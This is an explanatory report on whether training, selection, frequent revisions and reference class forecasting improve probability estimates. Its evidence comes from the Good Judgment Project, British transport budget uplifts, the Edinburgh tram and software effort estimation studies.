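| Year | Untrained forecasters | Their score | Trained forecasters | Their score | Improvement |
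|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 0.42 | 119 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 194 | 0.39 | 205 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 116 | 0.34 | 97 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 131 | 0.38 | 102 | 0.35 | 7% |

These improvements are modest but consistent. On a question with two outcomes, scoring 0.38 instead of 0.42 is equivalent to always giving the correct outcome a probability of about 56% instead of 54%. That is a good result for less than an hour, especially on hard questions about real events.

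It is unclear which part of the training worked. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of its principles they had used. Forecasts marked as using comparison with similar cases were more accurate than average, while those marked as using a review of past mistakes were much less accurate. Chang and colleagues suggest that people probably did such reviews after a bad forecast, so the reviews may not have made anyone worse. Likewise, comparisons may have been easiest on predictable questions, so they may not have caused the higher accuracy.

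Practice without training seemed to help little. In the second year, untrained forecasters with a year's experience had the same average score as untrained newcomers, 0.39. In the third year, they did slightly worse than newcomers, 0.36 against 0.33. The organisers had moved the top 2% of forecasters into a separate group, which made the veterans' average slightly worse, but if a year of practice helped much, the effect should still have been visible.

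The veterans had been able to see their scores and rankings, whereas Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants, who improved after one round of feedback, saw a graph of their calibration. A Brier score combines calibration with discrimination and the difficulty of the questions, so a forecaster with a poor score can't tell from it whether she was too sure of herself or knew too little.

### Training or selection?

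The Good Judgment Project's best results came from people it had selected. After the first year, Mellers and colleagues put the 60 best performers in five teams of 12 and called them superforecasters. The table compares second-year scores for forecasts that people made at different times while a question was open.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
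| Trained, working alone | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Untrained, in teams | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Trained, in teams | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle period, training lowered the score of people who worked alone by about 8%. The superforecasters' score was half that of untrained people who worked alone. Most of this difference came from who the forecasters were and how they worked together, so a company would be badly mistaken to credit its training for a difference this large.

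*Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that superforecasters did not fall back towards the average in either of two successive years. They should have done so if their top scores in the first year had been luck, so some skill must have lasted. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which covers 743 forecasters over two years, also found that individual differences in accuracy were surprisingly consistent. Better forecasters tended to be more open-minded and to have higher cognitive ability and more political knowledge.

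But the elite teams may also explain why the superforecasters' scores didn't decline. With so many competitors, luck probably contributed to at least some of the best scores in the first year. If the superforecasters did just as well without that luck, something else must have improved, such as their motivation or the quality of the discussion. To isolate the effect of the teams, researchers could randomly assign half of the top performers to elite teams and leave the other half working alone.

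Identifying the best estimators is also harder in a software company. The Good Judgment Project could choose from well over a thousand people who had all answered questions from the same list. A manager whose ten developers each estimate different work may struggle to tell the best estimator from the one with the easiest tasks.

### Small and frequent revisions

Forecasters in the tournament could change their probabilities as often as they liked until a question closed. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues reported in 2020 that forecasters who made frequent, small revisions tended to be more accurate. Chang and colleagues had already found that people who made more forecasts per question had better scores in each of the first three years, though not clearly in the fourth.

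We would expect people who follow Bayes' rule to revise their forecasts often and by small amounts, because most news about a distant event is weak evidence. Someone who rarely revises has to make a large change later or leave an outdated forecast in place. Frequent large changes may be a sign of overreacting to each piece of news.

However, part of the advantage comes from the scoring. The tournament averaged a forecaster's score over every day that a question was open and carried her last forecast forward until she changed it. Suppose a question is open for 100 days, and halfway through, news makes the event that eventually happens 90% likely. Someone who says 50% and never returns will score 0.50. Someone who says 50% and moves to 90% on day 50 will score

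0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.26

although her first forecast was no better. Revising also takes effort, so those who do it often may be more interested or better informed. Asking people to revise more often might not make them as accurate as those who choose to.

Mellers and colleagues found that training improved accuracy in both of the first two years, even after they controlled for when people made their first forecast and how often they updated it, so training did more than encourage people to revise.

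The scoring advantage of regular updates has practical value for a project leader. If she updates her forecast every month, her client can react in month six to a delay that would otherwise come as a surprise in month 24. The updates also leave a written record of what she believed and when. But they won't show whether her original estimates are too low unless she keeps those estimates and compares them with the final results.

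### Do the gains last?

Most experiments on calibration training provide little evidence about whether improvements last. Stone and Opel trained and tested their students in the same two-hour session. Half of Kelly and Mandel's analysts took the second test within about a day of finishing the course. Improvements measured so soon may come from advice that is still fresh in people's minds, or from the notes that Stone and Opel's students could keep.

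The tournaments provide better evidence. Forecasters received training at the start of a season that lasted about nine months, and Chang and colleagues found that trained forecasters were still more accurate at the end of the season in all four years. But in at least the first two years people could reread the material, and the organisers revised the training between years. The results therefore don't show how long the benefit of a single session would last without reminders.

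They also don't show that it would carry over to a person's own work. The tournament forecasters predicted events they had no part in, while a developer estimating a task is also predicting her own performance. Researchers could test this directly by training developers on records of their own tasks, randomly assigning some to keep receiving their hit rates, and comparing the two groups' confidence a year later. Weather forecasters don't depend on a single lesson, because they get new results every day.

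## Does it help to forecast from records instead of memory?

A project leader who finishes too few projects to learn from her own results can use records of other people's projects. In reference class forecasting, a planner predicts a project's result from the recorded results of similar finished projects, instead of trying to foresee what will go wrong in this one. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) credits the idea to Kahneman and Tversky and divides it into three steps. The planner chooses a class of similar projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution.

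### Ten finished projects

Suppose a company has finished ten similar projects, with these overruns:

−10%, 0%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 25%, 35%, 50%, 80%, 200%

Its developers estimate that the next project will take 1,000 hours. Adding 50% to the estimate would have been enough for eight of the ten past projects. The table compares the resulting budget of 1,500 hours with two others.

| What the company wants | Addition | Budget (hours) |
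|---|---|---|
| An even chance of staying within budget | 22.5% | 1,225 |
| The average effort over many such projects | 41.5% | 1,415 |
| A budget that would have sufficed in eight of the ten | 50% | 1,500 |

Flyvbjerg recommends the first option only for investors who accept a high risk or who can cover overruns on some projects with savings on others. But the savings would not fully cover the overruns here, because a few large overruns pull the average above the midpoint. If the company budgeted 1,225 hours for every project, it would run short by an average of 190 hours per project. In *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021) therefore recommend using the average to judge whether a project is worth its cost.

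The 1,500-hour budget is also less likely to be enough than the past projects suggest. If the new project is equally likely to rank anywhere among the eleven, the chance that its overrun is no larger than the eighth-smallest past overrun is 8 ÷ 11, or 73%. There is also a one-in-six chance that adding 50% would cover fewer than 60% of such projects in the long run. That chance falls below 1% with 30 finished projects and a budget that would have covered 25 of them. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, suggest starting with at least 20 to 30 projects.

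### British transport budgets

In 2003 the British Treasury told planners to use data from past projects to correct their estimates for optimism. A year later the Department for Transport published uplifts, which are percentages to add to cost estimates. Flyvbjerg had calculated them with the consulting firm Cowi. The department's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) recalculates the uplifts using many more projects. The table shows the uplifts that would have covered 50% and 80% of the projects in each class.

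| Type of project | Projects, 2004 | 50% | 80% | Projects, 2020 | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% | 977 | 16% | 47% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% | 355 | 19% | 60% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% | 117 | 20% | 62% |

The middle figure for rail fell by more than half when the number of projects grew from 46 to 355. Uplifts from a few dozen projects can therefore be far from what a larger sample would give. (Flyvbjerg's article also contains a slip. It gives £504 million as the budget for a £300 million metro at 80% certainty, but that is the figure for 90%. The correct one is £471 million.)

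Planners first used the uplifts in October 2004, for a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million, or 25%, for risk and optimism. The engineering firm Ove Arup, which reviewed the plan for the Scottish Parliament, applied the rail uplifts instead. It calculated that the promoters would need £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance.

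The warning does not seem to have made the promoters much more cautious. In a draft business case the following year, the project team was more than 95% sure of staying within its funding. Flyvbjerg and Budzier think that data available at the time pointed to a 20% risk of exceeding it, four times what the team implied. The team also used a conventional risk analysis, in which experts typically list what could go wrong and guess how likely and how expensive each event would be. This put the extra cost at 15%, with 90% certainty. The tram eventually overran by 52% in real terms. Flyvbjerg had helped to design the uplifts, so he was not a neutral judge of whether the project had allowed enough for optimism, but the size of the overrun supports him.

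### Have overruns fallen?

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) is the most direct evaluation of the British policy, and its results make the policy look like a great success. It covers 39 large transport projects that the government approved after 2003 and that finished before 2019. Their average overrun was 5%, compared with 38% in a 2002 review of 50 large public projects.

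This comparison exaggerates the improvement. The 2002 review covered several kinds of project, while 35 of Park's 39 were road schemes, and roads had smaller overruns to begin with. In Flyvbjerg's data their average overrun was 20.4%. If planners add 15% to estimates that are too low by that much, and nothing else changes, the ratio of cost to budget becomes

1.204 ÷ 1.15 = 1.047

which leaves an overrun of 4.7%. That is also the average Park found for roads. The exact match is a coincidence, but it suggests that larger budgets alone could account for the low overruns. This is a real benefit, since a realistic budget is the purpose of the method. It is just closer to 15 percentage points than to 33.

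The results of individual projects remained hard to predict, ranging from 58% under budget to 176% over, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. Similarly, Buehler's students became less biased but no more accurate after connecting past assignments to a new one.

Park also compared the British projects with 68 American ones whose planners had not used reference classes. The British budgets were meant to be enough for 50% of projects, and 62% stayed within them. The American budgets were meant to be enough for 70%, but only 53% stayed within them. The difference between 62% and 53% could easily be due to chance. The stronger evidence is that the American planners clearly missed their target (p = 0.002), while the British met theirs. But the two countries may differ in many other ways.

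The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* is similarly encouraging. Once planners had included uplifts and contingencies, rail cost estimates rose by only 7% on average from one project stage to another.

Park's sample leaves out projects that governments cancelled or have not finished, including some of the worst. For example, HS2, a British high-speed railway, may cost up to £102.7 billion, double the 2020 estimate, and open fully up to 13 years late, according to the National Audit Office's *DfT makes progress but must get reset of HS2 right this time*.

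De Reyck and colleagues, who reviewed the 2020 figures for the government, found the analysis rigorous but wanted better evidence that the forecasts work. They asked for a comparison of forecasts made since 2004 with what the projects cost, and for a test on projects that had not been used to set the uplifts. They also doubted the government's 200% uplift for early-stage IT projects, because the newer data gave 69%, and wrote that the old figure may never have been accurate.

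### Which projects are similar?

A planner can change the forecast by changing which past projects count as comparable. Suppose the three projects with the largest overruns in the earlier example all used an outside supplier, and the new one won't. The manager could leave them out, and 1,350 hours would have been enough for all seven others. She might be right that suppliers cause overruns, but leaving those projects out also lets her justify asking for 150 hours less.

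Flyvbjerg says the reference class must be broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison. He would allow a smaller uplift only if managers have evidence that they estimate significantly better than their colleagues did on the earlier projects. Flyvbjerg and Budzier add that other downward adjustments can reintroduce optimism. In Edinburgh, for example, the promoters expected their contracts to reduce the risk, but nobody had tested this when they wrote the final business case.

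The Department for Transport's 2020 review describes several studies that tested reference class forecasting with different classes. Batselier and Vanhoucke tried four classes on 56 construction projects and found the method more accurate than two conventional ones. It worked best when the class consisted of projects from the same company. But a study of 65 projects at a chemical company concluded that the method suits only large projects that fall into uniform groups. Companies therefore face a dilemma, because the most useful class is usually also the smallest.

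A study of 420 buildings in Turkey used three quarters of the data to make forecasts and the rest to test them. Reference classes gave the most accurate forecasts early on, while regression and another statistical method did better once the design was finished. This makes sense, because planners can see from a detailed design how the building differs from others.

Some of the other evidence in the review is weaker. Its claim that reference class forecasting makes offshore wind farms more likely to finish within budget is based on studies of nine and ten projects. Those studies recommended larger budgets, and any method that raises the budget makes a project more likely to finish within it. The review is also not an independent assessment, because Oxford Global Projects, the consultancy that wrote it, uses a database that grew out of Flyvbjerg's.

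A standard uplift also treats careful and careless estimates alike, so a team that has already allowed for typical problems may lose to one that has not. TransportXtra's *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries* (2017) reports that the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries objected to such large allowances because they distort comparisons between projects. Park mentions the risk that planners will respond by becoming more optimistic. If they cut their estimates by 13%, a 15% uplift only restores the original figures.

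### Money that gets spent because it is there

Flyvbjerg accepts that a generous reserve can weaken cost control, since builders may spend it just because it is there. He recommends combining uplifts with tight contracts, careful risk assessment and incentives to keep costs down. These precautions are sensible, but they do not show how much money larger budgets waste.

Researchers cannot detect this by comparing costs with budgets either. Suppose a road would have cost £110 million with a budget of £100 million. If its budget rises to £115 million and the builders spend it all, the overrun falls from 10% to zero while taxpayers pay £5 million more. To detect the waste, researchers would have to compare the final costs of similar roads with and without uplifts.

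A Danish railway project is the best-known case against reference class forecasting. Themsen (2019), in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, followed a programme to replace all the country's railway signals. Parliament granted 23.6 billion kroner for it in 2009, based on a reference class forecast. The railway organisation later announced that it would spend the entire 4.3 billion kroner reserve, finish at least nine years late and scale back the project's goals. Themsen concludes that the method does not make estimates more accurate, because people's biases unavoidably affect how any estimate is produced.

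One project cannot prove that, because a budget with an 80% chance of being enough should still fall short one time in five. The announcements don't show that the project would exceed its total budget. But they reveal a weakness in judging forecasts by cost alone, because a project that delivers less for the same money shows no cost overrun.

Planners may also not want to be accurate. Flyvbjerg expects the method to achieve little where cities compete for national funds, because a city that gives a realistic estimate may lose to one that doesn't. He wants independent bodies to check the forecasts, and would consider professional or even criminal penalties for people who consistently mislead. Kahneman was more hopeful, and told Park that the method should also reduce deliberate understatement, as long as independent agencies carry out a check. Park thinks the British results support Kahneman.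 They fit his view, since a compulsory uplift raises the budget whether the original estimate was a mistake or a lie, but planners who expect the uplift can still lower their estimates to offset it.

### Formulas and experts

Software companies can also use their records to build formal models, which calculate effort from features such as a program's size. But in a 2007 review, Jørgensen found that expert estimates were on average as accurate as those from sophisticated models, even when the experts had no structured method to follow. Few software companies use formal models.

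This may be because developers and models each have information that the other lacks. A developer may know that one part of the system is a mess, which no column in the database records. A developer in a hurry may also forget to allow for testing, which a model's estimate would still include. Combining the two might therefore help. The Department for Transport's review describes a study of eight car manufacturing plants in which a forecast that combined a statistical model with a reference class had a smaller error than either alone. However, eight plants are too few to settle the matter, and the study did not cover software projects.

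With little data, a model that is honest about its uncertainty may be of no practical use. In the earlier example, the ten projects took between 90% and 300% of their estimates. For a new project with an estimate of 1,000 hours, that is a range of 900 to 3,000 hours. The chance that the result falls inside is only 9 ÷ 11, or 82%. More generally, with n past projects, the chance that the next one falls between the lowest and highest is

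(n − 1) ÷ (n + 1)

so the company would need 19 projects before even the full range gave 90% certainty. With fewer, it has to widen the range beyond anything it has seen or assume that overruns follow a particular curve. A project leader can't plan her staff around a range of 900 to 3,000 hours, but a narrower one would claim knowledge that the company doesn't have.

More data does not solve the problem if the model does not account for differences between projects. Jørgensen (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic software development effort estimates*, imagines a company where 90% of projects of a certain type take less than 1,000 hours. If the company gives 1,000 hours as the 90% limit for every new project of that type, its estimates will be perfectly calibrated but won't identify which projects are likely to be large.

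### A different question

A company without enough data for a model can still change how it asks its developers about uncertainty. Jørgensen analysed an experiment in which 28 software professionals estimated the same 30 maintenance tasks, which a telecom company had already completed. Half gave a 90% prediction interval for each task. The others gave the probability that the actual effort would be between half and double their estimate. After each task, everyone saw the actual effort and whether it had fallen inside the range.

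To compare the groups, Jørgensen converted the second group's answers into 90% intervals by assuming that effort follows a lognormal distribution, which has a longer tail on the high side.

| | Gave a 90% interval | Gave a probability for a fixed range |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate of the 90% intervals | 66% | 88% |
| Average width divided by midpoint | 1.12 | 1.38 |
| Correlation between width and error | −0.08 | −0.05 |
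| Combined score (lower is better) | 4.28 | 3.92 |

The second group was much better calibrated. One person in the first group had a hit rate of only 10%, but without him the group would still have been overconfident by 19 percentage points.

The improvement came with wider intervals. For an interval centred on 100 hours, the average widths correspond to about 44 to 156 hours in the first group and 31 to 169 in the second. The second group still did slightly better on a score that rewards both calibration and narrow intervals. Its average, however, combines results ranging from 27 points of overconfidence to 25 points of underconfidence. Neither group gave wider intervals for the tasks on which it made larger errors, so the new question did not help people recognise which estimates were doubtful.

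The ten Norwegian consultants answered the same kind of question about their own work, and most were still overconfident, so the format is not enough by itself. The 28 professionals may have found it easier to be realistic because they were estimating other people's work and had 30 results to learn from instead of five.

A developer can check a fixed range against her own record, which is a practical advantage. *Looking Back on Previous Estimation Error* (Jørgensen, 2018) considers this kind of check as a way to improve judgements of uncertainty. If the ten projects in the earlier example were hers, she could count how many ended in each range before stating a probability for the next one.

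| Range (share of the estimate) | Projects inside | Starting point for her confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90–110% | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| 60–150% | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| 50–200% | 9 of 10 | 90% |

The count is only a starting point, since it would have misled the Norwegian professionals, whose estimates were improving. But if she wants to give the narrow range a 70% probability, she now has to explain why the next project will be so different from the last ten.

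### Why records go unused

All of these methods require someone to keep the original estimates and revisit them, which is less common than one might expect. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues reviewed several hundred forecasts for transport projects and found no reference class forecasts among them.

Sometimes the records no longer exist or are hard to obtain. The British government had told planners to learn from past projects, but its policy was to keep records for six years after the last entry, plus the current year. Park therefore could not examine British projects from before 2003 directly and had to rely on the averages in the 2002 review. In the United States, Park needed help from the Department of Transportation to obtain the financial plans.

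Companies that review their projects often collect explanations instead of numbers. Postmortems at Microsoft, for example, covered what had worked well, what had gone wrong and what the group should do better. These explanations may help a team avoid repeating a mistake, but the team can't use them to calculate a budget unless it also records its estimate and the actual effort.

Developers also have practical reasons not to consult old projects. The next task is usually urgent, they may not know how to summarise what they learned, and they may think the new task is unlike anything they have done before. The last reason especially limits the usefulness of a database of past projects, because developers who think their project is unique see no reason to consult it.

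It is hard to say how much companies lose by forecasting from memory. By 2009, researchers had written a lot about experience databases and project reviews, but had not reported whether these improved judgement-based estimates. Few had compared either method with ordinary learning on the job, as the experiment with individual reviews did.

People may ignore the record even when they hear it. Flyvbjerg retells Kahneman's story of a team developing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curriculum development, was then asked about similar teams and recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He thought his own team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.
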